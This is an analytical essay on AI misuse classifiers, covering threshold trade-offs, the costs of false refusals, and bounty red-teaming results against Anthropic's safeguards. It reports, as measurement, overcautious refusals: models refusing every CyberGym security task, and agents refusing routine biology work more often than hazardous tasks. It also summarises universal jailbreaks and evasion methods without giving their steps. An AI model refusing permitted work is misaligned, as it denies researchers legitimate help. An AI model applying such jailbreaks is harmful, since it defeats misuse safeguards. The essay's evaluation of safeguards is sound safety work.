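Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic's classifiers blocked nothing on its contractor platforms, while its first prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A developer with a working classifier can choose almost any point between these extremes by changing the threshold.

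### The trade-off curve

Suppose a classifier's scores for harmless exchanges follow a bell curve centred on 0, and its scores for attacks follow a bell curve of the same width centred on 4, measured in standard deviations. A stronger classifier separates the two groups further, so that attacks centre on 5. Each false-positive rate then corresponds to one threshold and one detection rate:

| Harmless exchanges flagged | Attacks the weaker classifier catches | Attacks the stronger classifier catches |
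|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 61% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 82% | 97% |
| 1% | 95% | 99.6% |
| 5% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a classifier's detection rate against its false-positive rate. As the developer lowers the threshold, the classifier moves along the curve and blocks more harmless exchanges for each extra attack it catches. In a billion exchanges that include 10,000 attacks, lowering the weaker classifier's threshold until it flags 0.1% of harmless exchanges instead of 0.01% blocks about 430 more harmless exchanges per extra attack caught. That number rises to about 6,700 for the step from 0.1% to 1%, and to about 106,000 for the step from 1% to 5%.

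Researchers often summarise the whole curve by the area under it (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless exchange. The weaker classifier has an AUROC of 99.8%, yet it misses 39% of attacks when it flags 0.01% of harmless exchanges. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found that some real detectors that read a model's internal activations also had a high AUROC but caught few attacks of a particular type at a realistic threshold. They recommend reporting the detection rate for each type of attack at a fixed, low false-positive rate.

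### When a block is worth its cost

Let $p$ be the probability that an exchange is harmful, $c$ the cost of a false refusal and $H$ the harm that a correct block prevents. Blocking the exchange costs $(1-p)\,c$ on average and prevents harm worth $p\,H$. The developer should therefore block when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{c}{H}$$

The left side is the odds that the exchange is harmful. If a correct block prevents 10,000 times as much harm as a false refusal causes, the developer should block any exchange with a probability of harm above about 0.01%. Of every 10,000 exchanges at that threshold, 9,999 are harmless, but blocking them is still the right decision. Anthropic's safety margin, which covers requests that are probably benign, follows the same logic.

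A classifier's score overstates this probability, because attacks make up a far larger share of its training data than of real traffic. Suppose half of the training examples were harmful and the scores are accurate for that mix. A score of 91% is then ten times as common among attacks as among harmless exchanges. If one exchange in 100,000 in real traffic is an attack, an exchange that scores 91% has only about a 1 in 10,000 (0.01%) chance of being harmful.

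The best threshold depends heavily on the ratio of $H$ to $c$. For the weaker classifier, with one attack in 100,000 exchanges, the rule gives these results:

| One correct block is worth | Harmless exchanges flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 false refusals | 0.08% | 80% |
| 10,000 false refusals | 0.5% | 92% |
| 100,000 false refusals | 2.3% | 98% |

A tenfold error in the estimated number of attacks moves the threshold as much as a tenfold error in the ratio, because the two affect the threshold only through their product.

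### Why developers don't know the ratio

A false refusal can delay someone who rephrases a question by a few seconds, or a security team in the middle of an incident by an afternoon. The harm is smaller if a weaker model answers instead and greater if the customer cancels. A developer could use surveys and cancellations to estimate the average harm, but the average would hide large differences between users.

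The harm that a block prevents is much harder to estimate, because it is the damage an attack would do multiplied by the chance that blocking the answer prevents the attack. Suppose an attack would cause $10 billion of damage and a false refusal costs $1. A correct block is then worth 10,000 false refusals if it has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the attack, but only 100 if the chance is one in 100 million. Attacks of this kind are so rare that nobody has the data to tell which probability is closer to the truth.

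A block also prevents little if the same person can get the answer elsewhere or succeed on the next attempt. After the US government restricted Fable 5, Anthropic proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria that bear on this part of the estimate: how far a jailbreak takes someone beyond the tools they already have (capability gain), how many kinds of attack it helps with (breadth), how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. The scores would rank jailbreaks by severity but wouldn't give a value for $H$.

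The rule is also weak because it treats every exchange separately. Someone who needs 50 correct answers to make a weapon may fail because of one block at a critical step, while a block at an easy step may make no difference. The average value of a correct block therefore depends on which requests the classifier catches, as well as how many.

### How developers set their thresholds

Anthropic's published papers estimate neither quantity. Instead, they limit false positives and then look for the highest detection rate within the limit.

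In 2025, Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their input and output classifiers. They considered only combinations that met three limits:

- at most 0.5 percentage points more false positives on WildChat conversations with several turns;
- at most 5% false positives on single WildChat questions;
- at most 5 percentage points more false positives on the over-refusal test OR-Bench.

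They chose the combination from these that caught the most attacks in their jailbreak dataset. The limit on longer conversations was ten times as strict as the other two and probably had the most effect on the result. Searching over both thresholds together makes sense because the classifiers share one allowance for false positives, and the developer should use most of it on whichever classifier catches more attacks per false positive.

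A year later, Cunningham and colleagues mostly used a single limit, a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat. Holding designs to the same refusal rate makes them easy to compare by how many attacks they stop. The main exception was the first stage of the two-stage cascade, where a flag only leads to a second check.

A fixed limit still implies a value for $H$. If a developer sets the weaker classifier in the example to flag 0.1% of harmless exchanges, it is acting as if one correct block were worth about 1,300 false refusals. Kramár and colleagues at Google made a similar judgement more explicitly when they weighted the false-positive rate ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks. Under that weighting, a correct block is worth 10,000 false refusals if one exchange in 100,000 is an attack, but only 1,000 if attacks are ten times as common.

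To apply a limit of 0.1%, the developer scores a large set of harmless conversations and sets the threshold so that only the top 0.1% exceed it. The conversations have to resemble real traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. One detector, MTK, then flagged between 12% and 27% of the harmless prompts from real users in another collection, ToxicChat, depending on which of four models it guarded. Real users write more unusual prompts than people who compile instruction sets, so more of their prompts score above the threshold.

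When Tehabsim and colleagues reset the thresholds using real prompts, they controlled false positives better but found large gaps in detection for some types of attack. Some of the earlier thresholds' apparent detection had come from flagging too many prompts of every kind.

Anthropic, by contrast, set its thresholds higher than its refusal allowance required. The exchange classifier refused only 0.038% of production traffic, less than half of the 0.1% allowance. This was good for users, but if Anthropic was willing to refuse 0.1%, it could have lowered the threshold and caught more attacks.

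### Improving the classifier

A better classifier shifts the whole curve, so the developer can catch more attacks without flagging more harmless exchanges. In the example, if a correct block is worth 10,000 false refusals, the weaker classifier at its best threshold catches 92% of attacks and flags 0.5% of harmless exchanges, while the stronger one at its best threshold catches 98% and flags 0.15%.

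Sharma and colleagues compared detection rates at fixed false-positive limits to test several ways of shifting the curve. Larger classifiers caught more attacks, and larger input classifiers also lost less accuracy on unfamiliar attacks. For classifiers of the same size, detection improved substantially with more training data, and it generally improved when they rewrote the examples in more ways.

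A larger classifier uses more compute on every exchange it checks, while the developer has to improve the training data only once per version. The most valuable training data came from the written rules for harmless content, which improved robustness by over 40%. Sharma and colleagues retrained the classifiers, leaving out one of three groups of examples each time: harmless chemistry, harmless subjects outside chemistry, and harmful subjects outside chemistry, such as phishing. Removing any group made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier. A classifier that never sees phishing marked as outside its scope, for example, may learn to flag wrongdoing in general instead of chemical weapons.

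Sharma and colleagues also found that classifiers performed best when trained from a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Classifiers trained from a model that had also learned to be helpful and harmless did worse, probably because that model had already learned a broader definition of harm. For example, it might treat all discussion of explosives as dangerous when the rules cover only chemical weapons. Starting from a base model adds nothing to the running costs.

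More data doesn't always help. Examples from automated red-teaming improved the classifiers in the 2025 prototype, but Sharma and colleagues left such examples out of the chemical-weapons version because many of the supposedly benign ones were too close to the harmful categories. Tehabsim and colleagues found that changing a detector's reference examples to catch more attacks of one type could make it miss more of another. This loss may not show up in an average detection rate, so a developer should check the rate for each type of attack before concluding that the curve has shifted.

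### Covering more topics

A developer can also block more topics. Suppose a classifier for chemical weapons flags 0.05% of traffic, and the developer adds a rule against all virology, which makes up another 0.5%. Even if the classifier recognizes virology perfectly and gets no worse at its original task, the refusal rate rises to 0.55%, 11 times what it was, and most of the people it now blocks are harmless.

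Refusal rates can't show which classifier is better when the systems have different rules. A wider rule can still improve security because an attacker has to disguise the subject itself, as with OpenAI's topic filter.

Anthropic widened its rules and enlarged the safety margin for Fable 5. At launch, it reported that its cyber classifiers covered offensive work broadly and kept the model from making any progress on a set of cyberattack tests. In these tests, the system blocked flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8. Nobody tried to evade the safeguards, so the result shows how much the rules covered but not how hard they were to evade.

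### What the refusals bought in 2025

In the automated tests by Sharma and colleagues, the share of successful jailbreaks fell from 86% to under 5%, and no single way of rewriting the prompts got answers to all ten questions. Tests with human attackers are more informative than tests with a fixed set of prompts, because people can adapt to the defence.

Participants in Anthropic's first bounty submitted 113 reports on the prototype. No report covered all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave, although nine covered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report covered more than five questions, and the best participant covered six across all their reports.

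Even these figures may overstate what attackers gained. Sharma and colleagues graded the answers with automated checklists, and think red-teamers mostly exploited the grading instead of defeating the classifiers. But red-teamers got paid once they reached half the detail, so some may have stopped before finding a stronger attack.

Red-teamers answered the hardest question in only four reports and the easiest in more than 30. Two red-teaming programmes with different questions could therefore produce quite different results for the same classifier.

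### What the 2026 red-teaming established

Cunningham and colleagues used eight questions and counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever an attack got at least half the detail of an unguarded model on more than five of them. They divided the number of vulnerabilities by the number of queries that red-teamers sent. The last column below adds 95% intervals, which assume that every query had an independent chance of success:

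| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Probe-first cascade | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

Cunningham and colleagues describe the probe-first cascade as the most robust of the four systems, but one vulnerability is far too little evidence to establish that. The intervals for the three later systems overlap almost completely. If two of them had true rates of 0.009 and 0.005, a programme would need about 7 million queries per system to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

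The counts also don't show that any one of the later systems is better than the original. Together, the three later systems had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the original rate, but even that difference falls slightly short of the usual standard for statistical significance. It is still reasonable to think the later designs are better, because judging answers in context closes a known gap, but the red-teaming counts provide only modest support.

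The intervals understate the uncertainty. Someone who works on one attack for 30 hours may send thousands of closely related queries, so the queries aren't independent. Before testing the last two systems, Cunningham and colleagues also replaced four of the programme's eight questions, gave participants sample questions with grading criteria, and raised the top reward to $35,000. Those changes probably helped attackers, which would make the later systems look less robust than they were. But the new programme paid less for attacks that covered fewer questions, which may have discouraged people from reporting them.

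Universal jailbreaks are a better measure of the danger the classifiers were meant to reduce. Red-teamers found four attacks that covered all eight questions on the original system, after an average of 27 hours by their own estimates. They found one on the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours. They found none on either cascade in the bounty programme, though the probe-first cascade faced an estimated 1,736 hours of attack.

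Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. If a bounty ends without a universal jailbreak, we therefore learn that the system resisted those participants for that long, but better-equipped attackers may still succeed. Cunningham and colleagues don't report a comparable success against the probe-first cascade, or say whether the same experts tried.

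Attackers who get through may also receive worse answers. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two evasion methods to harmless questions from GPQA Diamond, a hard science test, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one method and to 32.3% with the other. Guessing would score about 25%, so the first method removed roughly half of the model's advantage over guessing and the second removed 85%. Classifiers can therefore reduce the harm from attacks they miss, if they force attackers to use methods that make the guarded model less accurate. The gap between the two results suggests that attackers could look for methods that reduce accuracy less.

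### Tests of Fable 5

By the time Anthropic launched Fable 5, an external bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. The true rate could still be as high as about one every 330 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test. Anthropic wrote that preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, and that it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

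Another outside partner sent Fable single requests for help with cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none. This is a good result, but a system that refused every question about computers would get the same score, so robustness tests of Fable mean little without the false refusal rate at the same threshold.

### Strict at launch, looser later

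A developer that launches a model quickly has good reason to start with a strict threshold. It can loosen the classifier later to reduce false refusals, but it can't take back dangerous information that someone has already received. It also knows least about the classifier's weaknesses at launch, before many people have used or attacked it.

Waiting for a better classifier also deprives users of the new model's benefits. Suppose a developer needs 60 days to improve the classifier, and a strict version would remove those benefits from 5% of sessions. If the developer waits, everyone loses 60 days of benefits. If it launches immediately with the strict version, users lose the equivalent of three days, and they can still use the older model in the affected sessions. Anthropic took about two months to loosen Fable's biology safeguards, so these numbers are roughly realistic, although the share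 of sessions affected is a poor measure of how much work people lost.

Launching also provides better data, because real traffic shows which harmless requests score highest. Anthropic says it keeps Fable traffic for 30 days partly to reduce false positives.

The strategy can go wrong once the developer starts to loosen the classifier. Users complain about false refusals, but a missed attack may leave no trace, so most feedback favours a higher threshold. Commercial pressure also encourages loosening. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) presented Fable 5.1, with its adjusted safety interventions, as a possible model for releases that respond to customers' concerns. A developer should therefore repeat its red-teaming after every significant loosening instead of relying on the results from launch.

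The cyber classifier that Anthropic trained during the 18 days of export controls in June at first made Fable's safeguards stricter. Under the decision rule, the extra false refusals are hard to justify on security grounds alone, because weaker models could do the same work, so blocking a request prevented little harm. But a missed request could now also lead to another suspension for every user. A stricter classifier made more sense once Anthropic counted that as part of the harm from a miss.

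According to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*, BridgeMind tried to measure the effect by rerunning its coding tests when Fable returned. The debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9 and the refactoring score from 73.6 to 38.4. BridgeMind blamed frequent switches to Opus 4.8. Nobody has independently verified the results, and such large drops are hard to explain by fallback alone. If Opus 4.8 completed every diverted task, the debugging score could fall that far only if Opus did very badly on those tests. BridgeMind may have counted some interrupted tasks as failures.

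The August change to the biology safeguards did more than raise the threshold, since Anthropic described the retrained classifier as better at telling benign questions from dual-use ones. If so, users got fewer refusals without a matching loss of security. But Anthropic gave no detection rate for either version. Publishing both versions' rates on the same attacks would provide stronger evidence.

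## Whether the cost is low enough for developers to keep paying

Anthropic loosened Fable's safeguards several times in 2026, but it kept its classifiers running. A simple argument suggests that other developers should run classifiers too:

1. Classifiers add only about 1% to the compute needed to run a large model.
2. They refuse very few harmless requests.
3. Compute and false refusals are the costs that decide whether a developer deploys classifiers.
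4. Both costs will stay low as models improve.
5. Running cost is therefore no longer a reason to go without classifiers.

Cunningham and colleagues come closest to arguing that the running costs are low enough for developers to keep using classifiers. They say that overhead and refusals limited the use of the 2025 system, and that their own design meets the "stringent false positive and computational constraints required for deployment". They credit the probe-first cascade with keeping both overhead and refusals low. Anthropic adds that the new system is more robust, so developers don't have to give up security to get these improvements.

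Neither source guarantees that the costs will stay low, but both predict further improvements. For example, developers could use the classifier's scores to guide how the model writes its answer, or generate training examples close to the line between allowed and forbidden content. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which sets out how the company manages the risks of its most capable models, reports that safeguards of this standard proved feasible in practice. All these claims come from Anthropic, which has the best data on the costs but also an interest in its competitors taking on the same costs.

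### The compute bill in dollars

Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on inference, which means running its models to answer users. The published percentages would add these amounts:

| Overhead | Where the percentage comes from | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 23.7% | Anthropic's two classifiers of January 2025 | $2.37 billion |
| 5% | Amodei's figure for some models | $500 million |
| 1% | Anthropic's figure for traffic to Opus 4.0 | $100 million |
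| 0.83% | 3.5% of the original 23.7% | $83 million |

If customers pay this developer $20 billion a year, it has $10 billion left after inference for research, salaries and profit. Classifiers would take almost a quarter of that at the 2025 overhead, but less than a hundredth at an overhead of 0.83%. A company that worries at all about helping with a biological attack should be willing to pay that much.

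At this price, lost customers can easily cost more than the compute. If false refusals drove away 1% of customers, the developer would lose $200 million in revenue and save $100 million in inference. The net loss of $100 million is more than the $83 million it spends running the classifiers. A developer in this position should usually use more compute to check flagged requests if that keeps customers from leaving.

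The $83 million estimate also depends on the developer already having a good classifier. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* suggests that free classifiers are a poor substitute. LatchBio, a biology software company, tested six open classifiers on 33 tasks that concealed a biological threat and 40 routine research tasks. Llama Guard 4 caught the most threats, at 76%, but it also flagged 55% of the routine work. Nemotron accepted 88% of the routine work but caught only 9% of the threats. Shieldstral, a new classifier from the French developer Mistral, gave the routine tasks higher danger scores on average than the threats, so no threshold could make it useful.

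This was a harsh test, because LatchBio wrote the tasks itself and most of these guards don't specialise in biology. But it shows why a smaller developer can't count on getting Anthropic's results for 1% of its compute. It would first have to pay for the rules, training data and red-teaming.

### Refusals outside the narrow weapons topics

Anthropic's refusal rate of 0.05% is for classifiers that cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few people ask about. Cybersecurity requests are harder to classify because a request to find a flaw in a program looks much the same whether the user wants to fix the flaw or exploit it. By the earlier estimate, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were in cybersecurity.

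Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) compares its own model with three others on chat requests about cyber misuse:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 2.8% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.6% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 39.1% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.5% | 2.2% |

Muse Spark stopped far more attacks than the other models, but it also refused more harmless requests than any of them. This trade-off isn't fixed, since Gemini did better than GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 on both measures, and the previous version of Muse Spark refused 11.0% of the harmless requests, almost twice as many as the new one. Judging by Meta's naming, these Muse Spark figures are for the model without its system-level safeguards, so they reflect refusal training. Any classifier would add its own false refusals.

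A strict system may refuse all requests for some kinds of security work. CyberGym, a test of offensive security skill, asks a model to reproduce known software vulnerabilities. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 0% because it refused every task. Meta lists 78.8% for the same model. Meta excludes refusals before scoring, so it must have encountered fewer of them or taken the figure from elsewhere. A security team that uses Claude through the ordinary API could therefore find it useless for this work, even if Claude refuses only a tiny share of all the requests it receives.

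The low rate doesn't hold in professional biology either. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), the larger test from which LatchBio drew its tasks, tested AI agents on routine laboratory research and on tasks with a hidden hazard. Agents refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the hazardous ones, and nearly every agent refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. The hazards were well disguised, so the results mostly show that the safeguards react to how a request looks.

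In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent the same protein-design prompts to 19 models and found refusal rates from under 1% to about 95%. They point out that a refusal can end an automated research pipeline, because each step needs the previous step's result. They also note that it is still unclear whether strict filters prevent much harm or mainly hinder research.

Classifiers that enforce narrow weapons rules refuse very few harmless requests in ordinary traffic. Once a developer extends the rules to cybersecurity and biology, the classifiers refuse a larger share of harmless requests from security researchers and biologists.

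### What makes developers switch classifiers on

Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* describes the real-time classifiers that the company switched on in May 2025, seven months before it tried the cheaper 1% system on live traffic. Claude Opus 4, the first model to get them, was expensive to run, so the classifiers probably added an overhead closer to 5% than 23.7%, which is still several times today's. Anthropic then adopted the exchange classifier, which used 50% more compute.

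Anthropic seems to have decided which models got its strongest safeguards mainly by how dangerous it thought each model was. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models from ten developers on 398 prompts about dangerous or dual-use biology, which a model should refuse for the general public, and 144 harmless prompts, which it should answer. Most of Anthropic's larger models refused over 90% of the dangerous prompts, but Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 41.1% and Claude Sonnet 4 only 28.1%. The paper attributes the gap to Anthropic's policy of applying its strongest safeguards to its most capable models. Cost may also contribute, since the same classifier adds a larger percentage to the cost of running a cheaper model.

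Meta gives a similar reason. In its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, the company judged that the first Muse Spark, without safeguards, probably reached its "high risk" level for chemical and biological weapons. For version 1.1, Meta also could not rule out that level in cybersecurity. Its framework allowed a release only once safeguards had reduced the risk to "moderate or lower".

A developer has to believe that its model could cause serious harm before it will keep running classifiers. Lower compute use and fewer false refusals then make it easier to act on that belief and to extend the classifiers to more models.

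### Which developers run them

By the middle of 2026, the five largest American developers all had some form of blocking in biology, and all claimed safeguards in cybersecurity. The last column shows how often one of their leading models refused the dangerous *BioTIER* prompts. The figures are from the July tests by Marshall and colleagues, except for Grok's and Meta's labels, which need a note below:

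| Developer | Biology | Cybersecurity | Dangerous prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | System-level safeguards, details withheld | System-level safeguards, details withheld | 97.7% (Muse Spark 1.1) |
| Anthropic | Real-time classifiers since May 2025 | Real-time classifiers on its strongest models | 95.0% (Opus 4.8) |
| Google | Blocking in the API by July 2026 | Activation probes on Gemini | 73.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
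| xAI | Input filter | Input filter by July 2026 | 68.0% (Grok 4.20) |
| OpenAI | Two-stage classifiers since 2025 | Extra protections on GPT-5.5 | 52.3% (GPT-5.5) |

Meta measured its own figure. The xAI figure is for Grok 4.20, which is older than Grok 4.5, the model described in the model card that covers the cybersecurity filter.

The developers differ widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards. Anthropic has published its designs, but Meta writes that describing its full set of safeguards would weaken them. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) mentioned input filters for biological and chemical weapons but not for cyberattacks. In April 2026, the *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) still listed real-time safety monitoring as something to explore. Three months later, the Grok 4.5 card referred to an input filter for both biology and cybersecurity.

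Google's blocking in biology seems to be recent. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), one task hid an attempt to evade DNA order screening. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused it every time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rarely refused anything. When Marshall and colleagues first tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, none of its refusals came from the API. By July nearly all did, and its refusal rate on dangerous prompts had risen by 28 percentage points.

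Other developers show little sign of effective blocking. Weidener and colleagues wrote 15 plainly harmful prompts and sent each one to every model five times. Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek V3.2 and Meta's older Llama 3.3 each refused one of the 75 attempts, while GPT-5.5, Grok 4.20 and all four Claude models refused all 75. On *BioTIER*, Mistral's models refused about 10% of the dangerous prompts and DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6%. Neither comparison shows why these developers don't block more.

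Refusal rates are an imperfect guide to which developers run a classifier. GPT-5.5 answered nearly half of the *BioTIER* prompts although OpenAI has a biology filter, presumably because OpenAI allows more dual-use research. Results for the same model can also conflict. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, refused about 95% of the protein-design prompts in *RefusalBench* but fewer than 30% of the dangerous prompts in *BioTIER*. Different hosting services or grading methods might explain the gap.

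### Complaints and competitors

Complaints have changed how Anthropic's safeguards work. After the outcry over Fable's hidden safeguard, Anthropic abandoned the secrecy but kept the restriction.

Anthropic later reduced Fable's biology and cybersecurity blocks, again after complaints, but it had planned from the start to narrow its rules. In November 2026, five months after users first objected, Help Net Security reported that Fable still blocked most biology research tasks.

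Two apparent cases of weakening are harder to interpret. Between May and July 2026, GPT-5.5's refusal rate on dangerous *BioTIER* prompts fell by 15 percentage points, and Grok 4.20's fell by 12. Marshall and colleagues give no cause, but OpenAI and xAI might have responded to complaints, changed their rules or made a mistake. Both models already answered nearly all the harmless prompts, so the change barely helped the users this test represents. None of these cases shows a developer removing classifiers to save compute.

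Competitors advertise lighter filtering. xAI promises "high-precision and non-intrusive safeguards" for Grok 4.5 and says it never silently weakens the model or falls back to another one. It published this five weeks after Fable's launch, so Fable was probably the intended contrast. xAI argues that legitimate users should get the model's full abilities for science, engineering and the defence of critical infrastructure. It doesn't reject filtering, and reports that Grok complied with only 0.73% of forbidden requests under jailbreak attacks.

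Weidener and colleagues observe that developers now "openly compete on over-refusal metrics". This competition rewards developers who build a more accurate classifier, but also those who just raise the threshold for blocking, since customers don't see missed attacks. It is likely to improve safeguards only if outsiders publish the rates of both false refusals and missed attacks for the same system, as *BioTIER* does.

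Gemini's update is the best evidence that a developer can tighten its safeguards without refusing many more harmless requests. The share of harmless prompts it answered changed by no more than about two percentage points, while the share of dangerous ones it refused rose by 28. Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, refused 96.4% of the dangerous prompts, the highest rate among the 52 models, but also almost a quarter of the harmless ones. Most of the harmless prompts it refused were close to the line between safe and dangerous biology.

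### Open-weight models

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. A classifier runs alongside the model, so a user who downloads the model can leave the classifier out. Even a free and perfectly accurate classifier would protect only the copies that the developer hosts.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had the highest refusal rate of the open-weight models in *BioTIER*, at 47.1% of the dangerous prompts. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 prompts. Adding five other permissive models raised the total to just 388, so an attacker would gain little by trying several models.

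SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes that strict filters on closed models "offer little practical security" if capable and permissive open models are freely available. It estimates that open models are only about four months behind closed ones. If that is right, critics can fairly say that strict filters block biologists while providing very little protection.

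Defenders of strict filters can reply that DeepSeek's willingness to answer doesn't make it a substitute for Fable 5. They can point out that *BioTIER* counts substantive answers without checking whether they are correct or good enough to act on. Anthropic says that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some complex biological tasks and could give an attacker capabilities unavailable elsewhere. It also cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain biological or chemical weapons programmes.

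Both arguments can be right about different requests. Blocking a question that an older open model answers well prevents almost no harm, while blocking help that only the newest model can give might prevent a great deal, at least until open models catch up. Developers should therefore loosen their rules as that happens. Even a four-month delay may be valuable, because defenders can use the time to find and repair weaknesses.

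### Legal duties and company promises

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. These duties presumably let developers choose their own safeguards. Marshall and colleagues say the Act puts pressure on developers to formalise and standardise their risk analysis, but they still describe the field as one of voluntary measures, with no shared standards and little outside accountability.

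Company promises are also general. *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that developers' frameworks list safeguards such as refusal training and monitoring but don't specify which ones suit biological risks. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), for example, says the company aims to reduce the risk that its models contribute to weapons of mass destruction.

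Some promises have more force because they could oblige a developer to keep its classifiers. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, compared early policies from three companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that all of them set conditions for halting deployment if safeguards were inadequate. However, the developer usually judges for itself whether its safeguards are adequate, and it can rewrite the policy.

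Anthropic believes its policy influenced others, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar ones within months. That is some evidence that developers copy each other's commitments, but weaker evidence that they would keep expensive safeguards if a major competitor dropped them.

### As models and attackers improve

Classifiers could become cheaper relative to the models they protect if future models cost more to run and the classifiers stay the same size. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an essay on developers' safety plans, expects safeguards against misuse through an API to improve somewhat and classifiers to remain central to them.

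Covering more kinds of misuse raises the cost. In the $10 billion example, the system that costs $83 million sends 5.5% of traffic to its second classifier. Suppose the developer adds a cybersecurity system that has to send another 20% of traffic to a classifier of the same size, because so much programming resembles security work. That would cost about $300 million more and bring the total overhead to 3.8%, still less than the 5% that Amodei has reported for some models.

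Attackers can also raise the cost, as red-teamers did when their findings led Anthropic to adopt the exchange classifier. Fable 5.2 also monitors usage across requests to detect patterns of misuse, and the 1% figure doesn't include this extra work.

False refusals are harder to predict than compute. Fable's blocks fell sharply within a few months, but newer models don't always do better. Weidener and colleagues scored how well each model separated dual-use prompts from benign ones by subtracting its refusal rate on benign prompts from its rate on dual-use prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions without catching more dual-use requests, so it must have refused many more benign ones.

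More capable models also give developers a reason to restrict more subjects, as Anthropic did with biology on Fable 5. If the next model can do dangerous work in another field, people in that field will probably face the same broad blocks until Anthropic trains a more precise classifier.
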